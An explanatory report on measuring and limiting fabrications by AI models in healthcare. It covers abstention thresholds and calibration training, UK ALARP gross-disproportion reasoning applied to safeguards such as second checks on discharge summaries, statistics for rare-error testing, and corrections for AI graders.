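With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it is worth giving. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so declining is better. At exactly 90%, the expected score is 0, the same as for declining. With t = 0, there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so the rule rewards guessing, as an ordinary test does.

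Stricter thresholds produce more omissions. Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions and can perfectly estimate its chance of getting each one right. That chance is 98% for 600 of the questions, 80% for 200 and 40% for the other 200.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 172 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 800 | 52 | 80 |
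| 0.9 | 9 | 600 | 12 | 240 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 828 |

Moving from 0 to 0.5 is worthwhile because it removes 120 fabrications and loses only 80 right answers. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 loses four right answers for each fabrication it removes, and the last step loses 49 for each. Fabrication reaches zero only when the model stops answering, at least for this set of questions.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm an omission does compared with a fabrication. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm but consider this impractical for a general test, because the harm varies with the task and the user. A hospital that has worked through the chain for its own deployment is better placed to do this. It could run a second chain for omissions, find the threshold where the combined harm is lowest, and put that threshold in the standing instructions that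 the model receives with every request. The form of the omissions matters as well as their number, because a blank that reads "dose not found, check the chart" would probably do much less harm than a drug left off the list without notice.

The threshold sets only an upper limit on the fabrication rate. A model that followed t = 0.9 perfectly would be wrong in at most 10% of its answers, and usually in far fewer, because its confidence in most of them would be well above 0.9. In the table above, only 2% of the answers given at that threshold are wrong. All of this assumes that the model's confidence matches its real chance of being right, and much of the later research tests that assumption.

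### Do models follow the threshold?

Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring in each question. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer (thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9), all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the result shows that telling a model the stakes was not a dependable safeguard.

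As a simple addition, the researchers had each model answer twice and judge whether its two answers agreed, and they withheld the answer if the model found that they did not. With no scoring stated, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. That would be an excellent trade for a hospital, but both models would drop on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

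In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train the rule into a small model. They used mathematics problems with a different threshold each time, and scored the answers as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The model did not learn the rule. It declined to answer about equally often whatever threshold it received, and it declined too often even when the threshold was zero.

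Wu and colleagues had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence, p, and used a separate rule to withhold any answer whose confidence fell below the threshold. In one version, a right answer scored 2p − p² and a wrong one scored −p², so the model got the highest average score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 50%, a stated confidence of 0.9 scores 0.09 on average and a stated confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. On a hard mathematics test, withholding low-confidence answers improved the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers by more than it improved GPT-5's. Wu and colleagues also had the model mark individual doubtful steps in a solution, since deleting them would make the rest unreadable. Similar marking might suit a discharge summary, where a doctor could check any highlighted dose.

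In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues explained why the original rule had failed in training. The usual training method compares several answers to the same question and divides their scores by the spread between them. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, so the model never learns that the stakes differ. The researchers removed the division. They also scaled down the scores at high thresholds, where very large penalties would otherwise have made training unstable.

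The model then responded to the threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model declined about 49% of questions, up from 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This was still short of the 90% requested, even though the model declined nearly half of the questions. On competition mathematics the trade-off was better, because wrong answers fell much faster than right ones.

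The averages don't show how widely results varied by type of question. A larger model that He and colleagues trained in the same way met its targets on school mathematics, but on a version of SimpleQA its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. It could answer only about 8% of those questions correctly but did not decline enough of them. The SimpleQA result is more worrying for lawyers and pharmacists, because what they need is closer to checking a remembered fact than to solving an equation.

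Discharge summaries differ from both because the model is given the patient's records. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses training meant to discourage both wrong answers and needless refusals in tasks like this, where a model works from supplied documents. It measures confidence by the average probability of the words in an answer. This takes little computation, but a model can assign a high probability to a fluent sentence with the wrong dose.

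The hospitals' target would also be far stricter than any in these experiments. To guarantee a fabrication rate of 0.125% per summary by this method alone, the hospitals would need a threshold of 0.99875 for the whole document, which means a penalty of 799 points. A somewhat lower threshold might be enough, since most drafts would clear it easily. But He and colleagues trained their models only on thresholds up to 0.9 and tested them up to 0.95, where the penalty is 19 points.

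## When is a further safeguard grossly disproportionate?

No training method described so far would get a model to the hospitals' target on its own, so they would have to look at safeguards outside the model, such as a second check of every summary. Under the gross disproportion test from *Edwards*, they could leave one out only if

cost of the safeguard ÷ value of the harm it averts > disproportion factor

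An ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses a factor of 1. With a factor of 3, a safeguard that prevents £1 million of harm is compulsory unless it costs more than £3 million.

According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, the guidance on this calculation is for unusual work with no established good practice, or for sites where a disaster could happen. Checking AI-written summaries would count as unusual work. The calculation cannot justify dropping recognised good practice or accepting a risk in the unacceptable band, where HSE (2004) does not apply the gross disproportion test.

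### The suggested factors

The best-known factors come from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Its nuclear inspectors took these figures as their starting point, and its inspectors of other hazardous sites adopted similar rules of thumb.

HSE wrote *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* for its Hazardous Installations Directorate, which covered sites such as chemical plants. The document bases the factor on where a risk falls between broadly acceptable and unacceptable. The factor should be at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for a risk close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for one on the verge of being unacceptable. Inspectors use their judgement in between. In slides from a meeting of British pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2006), the factor is "rarely" more than about 30.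 HSE has no formula for choosing the factor.

HSE raises the factor as the risk grows because of a remark by Lord Justice Tucker in *Edwards* that cost carries less weight when the risk is greater. A higher factor also leaves room for mistakes in the estimates, which can lead to more deaths where the risk is high. But no court has given authoritative guidance on how to decide when a disproportion is gross.

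HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft, works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The draft values a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight one at £11,000, so preventing the explosion is worth

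(20 × £1,250,000 + 40 × £140,000 + 200 × £11,000) × 25 ÷ 100,000 = £8,200

With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to £82,000. Both sums are tiny compared with the damage an explosion would do, because an explosion is so unlikely. By contrast, each fabrication does little harm on average, but there are thousands of them.

### A second check on a million summaries

In the discharge-summary example, doctors miss 20% of major fabrications, and the million summaries lead to 16 serious harms a year. Suppose that each harm is valued at £200,000. This figure is invented, but it isn't far from HSE's draft values, which would average about £250,000 if one serious harm in ten were fatal. (Whether anyone should put a price on such harm at all is a separate dispute.)

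A second check that cut the missed share from 20% to 5% would leave 4 serious harms a year and avert 12, worth £2.4 million. Whether the hospitals must adopt it depends on its price and on the factor:

| Price per summary | Yearly cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £1 million | 0.4 | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| £5 | £5 million | 2.1 | May leave out | Compulsory | Compulsory |
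| £10 | £10 million | 4.2 | May leave out | May leave out | Compulsory |
| £25 | £25 million | 10.4 | May leave out | May leave out | May leave out |

At £1, the check is worth having whichever factor is used. At £5 and £10, whether it is required depends on the factor, and HSE's rules of thumb don't settle which one to use. An average patient's risk of death in this example is only just above the broadly acceptable level, which suggests a factor of about 2. But HSE expects duty-holders to consider the people most at risk, and the risk to a chronically ill patient who leaves hospital six times a year is well inside the middle band. If an assessor chose a factor of 5 for that patient, even the £10 check would be compulsory.

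The estimate of harm is also uncertain. If a missed fabrication were half as likely to injure someone as the example assumes, the ratio for the £5 check would rise from 2.1 to 4.2, and if it were twice as likely, the ratio would fall to about 1. HSE therefore expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the duty-holder varies the assumptions to see whether the answer changes. The draft checklist warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this uncertainty is not compelling evidence against a safeguard, unless the analysis already used the most cautious values. With a disproportion factor of 2 and a threefold uncertainty, the hospitals would need a ratio above 6, or a price above £14.40 per summary, to justify rejecting the check. A duty-holder with poor data would have to buy more safeguards than one with good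 data, which seems right, since otherwise duty-holders would have an incentive not to measure anything.

The hospitals could also apply the check selectively. In the version of the example that separates simple cases from complex ones, nearly all the harm comes from the complex half. Checking those 500,000 summaries at £5 each would cost £2.5 million and prevent about 16 harms, worth £3.2 million, so the benefit would exceed the cost. Checking the simple half would cost the same but prevent only 0.6 of a harm, worth £120,000, so the cost would be about 21 times the benefit. A hospital that looked only at the average could wrongly reject the check for complex cases.

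### Choosing between two checks

Suppose the hospitals can choose between two checks. With a pharmacist's check, which costs £5 a summary, 5% of major fabrications get through, as before. With an automated check, which costs £1 a summary, 8% get through. The automated check averts 9.6 harms, a benefit worth £1.92 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is about 0.5 for the automated check and 2.1 for the pharmacist's check.

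The pharmacist's check costs £4 million more than the automated check and averts 2.4 more harms, worth £480,000. The ratio for the extra spending is therefore 8.3, so with a factor of 3 an economist would choose the automated check. HSE's general principles, reprinted in its *HID’s approach to ‘as low as reasonably practicable’ (ALARP) decisions*, instead require duty-holders to compare each option with the present situation, not with the next cheapest option. On that comparison, the pharmacist's check passes with a factor of 3, and the hospitals must choose it because it is the safer of the two.

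The outcome therefore depends on the order of decisions. Hospitals that had installed the automated check the year before would start from a lower risk, and could reject the pharmacist's check as grossly disproportionate. HSE's rule may reward those who bought a less protective option early. Regulators who adapted the test for AI would have to decide whether to keep this rule, because AI users are likely to add checks one at a time.

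### What counts as a cost

The cost of a second check includes software, training, maintenance and the pay of the people who do the checking. It also includes lasting losses of productivity. HSE's example is a new guard that makes a machine less efficient, and a check that slows a ward's discharges would be comparable. The duty-holder must leave out any cost beyond what the safeguard needs, so the hospitals could not count the price of an expensive platform if a simple tool would do the job.

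Any money a safeguard saves reduces its net cost. If the £5 check also caught billing errors worth £2 million a year, its net cost would be £3 million and its ratio of cost to benefit would fall from 2.1 to 1.25. HSE does not require duty-holders to count the value of protecting their reputation, although a hospital might well consider it when deciding what to buy.

One-off costs should be spread over the years in which the safeguard works. Suppose a check costs £6 million to set up and £1 million a year to run. Over ten years, a typical period in HSE's guidance, it costs an average of £1.6 million a year before discounting, well below the £2.4 million of harm it averts each year. If a change of model forced the hospitals to rebuild it every year, it would cost £7 million a year, 2.9 times the harm averted. It is therefore harder to justify refusing a check that works with any model.

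Delay can harm patients as well as cost money. HSE does not let a duty-holder count costs that fall on the public, so a patient's annoyance at waiting for a summary doesn't count against the check. But if a safeguard increases the same kind of risk for somebody else, the duty-holder deducts that harm from the benefit. Suppose the second check delayed summaries, so that some family doctors kept using old drug lists and caused 3 serious harms a year. The check would then avert a net 9 harms instead of 12, and its ratio at £5 would rise to 2.8. The same deduction would apply to a filter that withheld correct information and to a check that took doctors away from other patients, since the doctors' salaries don't measure the harm to those patients.

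HSE disregards the financial viability of a project, so the hospitals could not justify skipping the check on the grounds that it would make the AI tool uneconomic. If AI drafting saved £4 of a doctor's time per summary and the check cost £5, they would do better to go back to writing summaries by hand.

That could change if Parliament adopted the Fingleton taskforce's alternative to gross disproportion. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an analysis by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, lists the factors duty-holders would then have to consider, including the hazard, the likely harm, the cost, any relevant policy guidance and whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. A hospital could argue that an expensive check would deprive patients of a useful tool. That argument has some merit where the tool makes care safer, but a vendor could make it about almost any safeguard.

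The UK government's own plan is narrower. *Building our nuclear nation*, published in March 2026, promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and to finalise the changes by the end of the year. By late September, some related clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late, according to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). The whole programme is still due to finish by the end of 2027, according to *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Until then, anyone who borrows the test for AI has to choose a factor without a statutory definition to guide them.

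### Cheaper checks and better models

A safeguard that was grossly disproportionate last year may not be this year. HSE expects duty-holders to keep looking for further measures, and warns that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. If the price of the second check halved each year, from £10 to £5 to £2.50, its ratio would fall from 4.2 to 2.1 to just over 1. The hospitals could have a sound argument against the check at first and be in breach two years later without changing their practice.

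HSE expects duty-holders to justify rejecting a safeguard. Its inspectors of hazardous sites expect them to adopt new technology unless they can show "unequivocally" that this would be grossly disproportionate. A few strict employers don't set the standard for everyone, but HSE's guidance on design lets inspectors ask whether the best existing practice has, in effect, become good practice. If several hospitals ran a cheap automated check without trouble, the others would need a reason not to.

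Progress in AI can make a better model compulsory while weakening the case for checking its work. Suppose a new model cut the fabrication rate from 2% to 1% for an extra 50p a summary. It would avert 8 of the 16 harms, worth £1.6 million, at a cost of £500,000, so the hospitals would have to switch. But with fewer fabrications left to catch, the second check would then avert only 6 harms instead of 12, and its ratio at £5 a summary would double to 4.2. Cheap checks would remain justified for a long time. At £1 a summary, the second check would still have a ratio below 1 with the new model.

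### Deciding how much to test

Testing also costs money, and the same kind of reasoning can show when to stop. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an AI system that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Di Francesco and two of the co-authors list HSE as an affiliation. The system can report a cracked weld as sound, but it cannot fabricate in the sense used here because it sorts images and writes no text.

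The researchers tested the system on 246 images, and it classified 231 correctly. They then compared three ways of inspecting a weld: a human inspector at £350 an image, the model alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector looks only at welds that the model classifies as having one of the two more serious defects. The two defects are cracking and "lack of penetration", where the weld metal doesn't reach deep enough into the joint. The expected cost of each method includes inspection, repairs and the risk that a missed defect makes the weld fail.

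| True state of the weld | Human inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (small gas holes) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The inspector alone is cheapest when a weld has a defect, because failures are so expensive. The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, since the inspector catches some of the model's false alarms before anyone pays for a repair. If the three defects were equally common, the hybrid would be cheapest overall once more than about 84.5% of welds were sound. Its weakness is that nobody checks a defective weld that the model has passed as sound. A hospital would have the same problem if its doctors read only the summaries that software had flagged.

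The model caught all 60 examples of lack of penetration in the test but still ranks below the inspector on that defect. A perfect score on 60 images doesn't prove that the model never misses. Di Francesco and colleagues still estimated about a 1 in 64 chance that it would call such a weld sound, and an average failure costs nearly £100,000.

More testing might show that the model is better than that. The value of information is how much the expected cost would fall if the decision-maker could learn more before choosing. Di Francesco and colleagues put it at up to £5,107 for 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, assuming that testing would remove all doubt about the model's reliability. For sound welds, further testing was worth nothing, because no likely result would change the choice of method. When planning an evaluation of an AI system, it is therefore useful to test where the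 result could change what you do, even if you are more uncertain about something else.

Suppose the second check costs £3 a summary, and the hospitals think it equally likely to avert 4 harms or 20, an average of 12. By an ordinary cost-benefit analysis they would leave it out, since it would cost £3 million and avert an average of £2.4 million of harm. A study to establish which number was right would have an even chance of showing that the check averts £4 million of harm, and adopting it would then leave the hospitals £1 million better off. The study is therefore worth up to £500,000.

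Under gross disproportion, however, the hospitals could not omit the check while they waited for the study, because the check's ratio of cost to benefit is only 1.25. Di Francesco and colleagues consider a model's risk ALARP when further verification would cost more than it is worth, which is a factor of 1 and so a weaker test than HSE's.

Raising the disproportion factor would not fully repair the method, because the factor is meant to give extra weight to safety and the £5,107 is a commercial saving. The study assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes, so where a weld has a defect, testing the model could not make the outcome safer than using an inspector. Testing could only show that the model is good enough to save the inspector's fee.

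Di Francesco and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic but chose it as the hardest comparison for the model. The result depends on it, because on their costs an inspector who missed just over 1% of welds with lack of penetration would be more expensive than the model alone. By comparison, the doctors in the discharge-summary example miss 20% of major fabrications.

### Removing a safeguard already in place

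A hospital with a good model will eventually want to stop paying for the second check. HSE's general principles allow a duty-holder to relax a control when circumstances change, provided that the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. Its guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites sounds stricter. It describes relaxation as "exceptional", and gives as examples new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

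A much better model could be a change of that kind. If the fabrication rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, the million summaries would lead to 1.6 serious harms a year without the second check, fewer than the 4 under the old model with it. Keeping the check at £5 a summary would avert 1.2 harms, worth £240,000, so it would cost about 21 times its benefit. That ratio is above every factor HSE has suggested, but below the 30 in the pipeline operators' slides. The hospitals would have a reasonable case for dropping the check if they had measured the new rate on their own patients and could restore the check if the rate rose.

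Savings without any fall in risk are a much weaker reason. Suppose the hospitals used the pharmacist's check and wanted to replace it with the automated one described earlier. They would save £4 million a year and cause 2.4 additional serious harms, valued at £480,000. The swap would break HSE's rule against choosing a less protective option to save money, even though the saving is more than eight times the value of the harm.

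The hospitals would have a stronger case if the automated check caught as many major fabrications as the pharmacists did. They could then switch and keep the whole saving, but they would have to prove that the two checks were equally good. The pharmacists let through only about 400 major fabrications in a million summaries, so a trial on a few hundred summaries would probably not include one that they missed.

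## How can the error that remains be measured?

A trial that finds no errors shows only that errors are probably rarer than some limit, which depends on the number of outputs checked. The tests of SmartGuideline, the tool that answers clinicians' questions from British guidance, illustrate how much a clean result can prove.

### Reading a result of zero

The MHRA published two sets of figures for these tests. Its workshop report gives no major fabrications in 333 SmartGuideline answers, against 6 in 80 from GPT-4o. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives 0 in 413 for what appears to be the same test, and the same figure for GPT-4o. The 413 may be the total for both systems (333 + 80), entered by mistake as SmartGuideline's own. Or AutoMedica, the developer, may have run another 80 tests without a fabrication or an omission. Both reports give 35 omissions, so SmartGuideline's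 omission rate was either 10.5% or 8.5%.

The final report also describes a separate test of a later version, in which doctors received answers from either that version or GPT-4o without knowing which. On 436 questions, the later version produced 0 fabrications and GPT-4o produced 23. The later version answered far more of the questions than the earlier one had, with only 5 omissions (1.1%) against 3 for GPT-4o. The 23 fabrications are not directly comparable with the earlier 6, which were all major. In 12 of the 23 cases, the information was correct but the source material did not support it.

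To see what a zero is worth, suppose that a system's true fabrication rate is p and that its errors are independent. The chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

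p ≈ 3/n

When a test finds no errors, statisticians use the rule of three, which divides three by the number of answers checked to get an approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence. For 333 answers without an error, the limit is 3/333, or about 0.9%. When a test finds errors, statisticians calculate a range for the error rate instead.

| Test | System | Fabrications | Observed rate | Rates compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
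|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 0 of 333 | 0% | Up to 0.9% |
| Early version | GPT-4o | 6 of 80 | 7.5% | 2.8% to 15.6% |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 0% | Up to 0.7% |
| Later version | GPT-4o | 23 of 436 | 5.3% | 3.4% to 7.8% |

The ranges for the two systems don't overlap, so the tests are strong evidence that SmartGuideline fabricates less than GPT-4o. AutoMedica designed the study to detect that difference. It expected fabrication rates of zero for its own tool and about 5% for GPT-4o, and calculated that 203 answers from each would be enough. But even if none of its tool's 203 answers had contained a fabrication, a true rate of 1.5% would still have been possible. A trial large enough to show which of two systems fabricates less can therefore be too small to show that the better one is safe.

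The final report scores each system's risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. It gives SmartGuideline's fabrications the lowest score for likelihood because the testers had seen none. This score is generous, since a rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 fabrications in a service that answered a million questions a year. The report gives omissions the lowest score for severity, on the grounds that a clinician who gets no answer has nothing wrong to act on, although participants in the MHRA's own workshop had disagreed.

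The rule of three also assumes that each answer is an independent trial. To test consistency, AutoMedica put 1,000 questions to SmartGuideline ten times each and found that the answers varied mostly in their wording. Even if all 10,000 answers had been correct, the upper limit would be closer to 3/1,000 than to 3/10,000, because asking the same question again reveals little about other questions. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because SmartGuideline always chooses the most likely next word, which makes its answers repeatable whether or not they are correct.

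An overall limit is a poor guide to the error rate in small groups of patients. If 40 of the 436 questions had concerned children, the limit for children would be 3/40, or 7.5%.

### How many outputs a low rate requires

The rule also gives how many error-free outputs are needed to support a claimed error rate. A claim of 1% requires 300 error-free outputs. The discharge-summary target of 0.125% requires 2,400, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000. If an expert needed five minutes to check each output, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person.

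A system that meets the standard can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate were half the permitted one, it would have only a 22% chance of producing the required number of outputs without an error. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, it would fail about one time in four. Testers can allow for this by checking more outputs and tolerating a few errors. With one error, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, so the hospitals would need roughly 3,800 summaries instead of 2,400. Testers should choose the number in advance, because if they keep going until the result looks good, it eventually will.

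The residual error rate matters most for patients, but it is harder to measure because it is lower. In the discharge-summary example it is 0.16%, so an expert who rechecked 1,000 reviewed summaries would find 1.6 major fabrications on average, and would have a 20% chance of finding none.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces, a Dallas company whose AI summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit, for "severe" ones. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company in September 2024.

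Paxton's office alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. Pieces paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain what any accuracy figure in its marketing means and how it was calculated. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models its products are based on, what the products are for, and which known limitations or misuses could harm patients.

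Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said the press release misrepresented the agreement, which concerned only how the company reported its rates and did not mention safety. It added that the industry had no common system for classifying the severity of fabrications in hospital summaries.

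The company was right that the lack of a common standard for "severe" fabrications is a problem, because a vendor can lower its reported rate by narrowing the definition. But that gives a vendor more reason to publish its definition next to the number, which is roughly what the agreement requires.

Pieces had enough summaries for a large test. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company had generated more than 5.4 million, which would have contained about 54 severe fabrications even at the advertised limit. But only summaries that somebody has checked count towards the 300,000. If hospitals made few complaints, that would be weak evidence of a low fabrication rate, because doctors can't report fabrications they don't notice.

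### Correcting an AI grader

Since few organisations can pay experts to read 300,000 documents, many developers use a second language model to grade the output of the first. The grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of fabrications that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves alone. The rate at which it flags outputs therefore mixes real fabrications with false alarms:

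flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction for AI graders. Rogan and Gladen introduced it in 1978 to estimate disease prevalence from an imperfect test.

Suppose a grader flags 5% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true rate is then

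(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

1,000 outputs would include about 26 fabrications. The grader would catch 21 of them and wrongly flag 29 sound outputs, so the uncorrected rate would be 5%, nearly double the true rate, even though the grader misses a fifth of the fabrications.

False alarms matter more as fabrications become rarer. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski describes a model that searches news reports for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having happened that day. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, about ten out of eleven of its alerts are false. If the grader in the example checked a system that met the hospitals' target of 0.125%, about 30 out of 31 of its flags would be false. It would flag 3.1% of that system's outputs, compared with 3.0% for a system that never fabricated.

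The correction also depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the grader's specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the same 5% flag rate would imply a true rate of 1.3%, and if it were 98%, it would imply 3.8%. People therefore have to grade some of the same outputs to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how the uncertainty in this human-graded set carries over into the final figure. If experts had graded 200 sound outputs and 200 fabricated ones, the estimate of 2.6% would have a margin of about 3 percentage points either way, however many outputs the AI had graded. Grading 2,000 sound outputs would shrink the margin to about 1 point. Grading more fabricated outputs would hardly help, because at a low fabrication rate nearly all the uncertainty comes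 from the false alarms.

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, confidence intervals calculated from uncorrected AI grades almost never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should.

### When human grading alone is better

If experts have to grade outputs anyway, they could skip the AI grader and estimate the fabrication rate directly from a random sample. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for the same number of human grades. The AI grader helps most when about half of the outputs are wrong. As a rule of thumb, it must be wrong less often than the system it grades to improve on the experts' estimate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is right 95% of the time on both sound and fabricated outputs gives a more precise estimate than the experts alone only if the fabrication rate is above about 6%. For a grader that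 is right 99% of the time, the threshold is about 1%.

Lee and colleagues tried seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better, and none passed this test. One did pass on an easier benchmark. For a medical system whose fabrication rate is well below 1%, the experts' time would usually be better spent reviewing the outputs directly.

A newer method makes better use of a mediocre grader. It starts from the experts' result and uses the AI only to adjust for an unusual sample:

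estimate = experts' rate + λ × (AI's flagged rate on all outputs − AI's flagged rate on the experts' sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the AI's grades follow the experts'. Suppose experts find 30 fabrications in 1,000 outputs, a rate of 3.0%. The AI flags 5.4% of those 1,000 but only 5.0% of all outputs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of fabrications than the full set. With λ = 0.4, the estimate falls to 3.0 − 0.4 × (5.4 − 5.0) ≈ 2.8%. If the AI's grades were uninformative, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay at about 3.0%. With the grader from the earlier example and a very large number of AI-graded outputs, 1,000 expert grades would be about as informative as 1,460 without the AI, a useful reduction in expert grading but far from a replacement for it.

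The two methods fail in different circumstances. Lee and colleagues show that the adjustment method can give a wrong estimate if the expert-graded outputs contain more fabrications than ordinary use does, for instance because someone filled the set with hard cases. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that situation, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

A grader's sensitivity and specificity may change with the model under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI graders mark mathematics and biology exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. (The grader in the worked example scores 0.77.) In biology, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.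 Applying one correction to both models in biology could produce a confident estimate that ranks the less accurate model higher.

Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's quality separately on each model and publishing the results with their margins of error. A hospital that changed its drafting model would therefore need new human grades even if it kept the same grader. This would remove much of the saving from AI grading, at least until the hospital had evidence that the grader performs equally well on both models.

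### Graders that share the same faults

A correction based on human grades can account for an AI grader's mistakes. But if AI also produces the test material or the reference answers, the mistakes may go unnoticed. The MHRA met this problem in a project with Philips, which was developing a tool to write the summary section of radiology reports. Philips used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic reports, had a model summarise reports, and used another model to grade the summaries. The MHRA called the risk "circularity", meaning that the models might reinforce one another's errors and biases instead of catching them.

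Two radiologists reviewed the grader's scores on 70 summaries. They accepted 78% of its scores for groundedness, which measures whether a summary sticks to the findings in the report, and 65% of its scores for completeness. Even these figures may overstate the grader's reliability, since accepting an existing score is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

The grader's mistakes followed a pattern. It gave high marks to nearly everything and counted omissions as unsupported statements. It also gave higher marks to summaries that made recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery, which a radiologist would not normally suggest. A developer who used this grader to choose between versions of a model could end up with one that recommended surgery more often.

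Participants in a later workshop, in February 2026, made a similar point about a tool that summarises NHS patient records. They saw practical value in AI grading but warned that the grader might share blind spots with the model it checks, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes from the same project that an AI grader does not provide enough assurance on its own.

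### When human graders disagree

Human grades are the reference for all these calculations, and they contain errors too. In another part of the Philips project, two radiologists compared 20 real reports with synthetic versions and scored them from 1 to 5. Their scores showed no significant correlation with each other, except on how professional the language of the real reports was, where one tended to score high when the other scored low (a correlation of −0.52). The MHRA suggests that the sample may have been too small or that the radiologists needed more training in the criteria. The radiologists agreed somewhat better when they scored the 70 summaries, but the MHRA thought the scale of 0 to 10 was too fine and recommended three or five levels.

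Graders should agree more often on a question such as "does the record support this dose?" than on a score for professionalism. They also need a written definition of a major fabrication, and a third expert to settle cases where two graders disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that a procedure like this has already resolved any disagreement.

When two graders check the same documents separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many fabrications both missed. Suppose the first grader finds 40 fabrications and the second finds 36, including 30 that the first also found. The second grader caught 30 of the first one's 40, or 75%. If the second grader caught 75% of all the fabrications, the total is 36 divided by 0.75, or 48. Together the graders found 46, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because fabrications that are hard for one expert to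 notice tend to be hard for the other.

### Test questions and real questions

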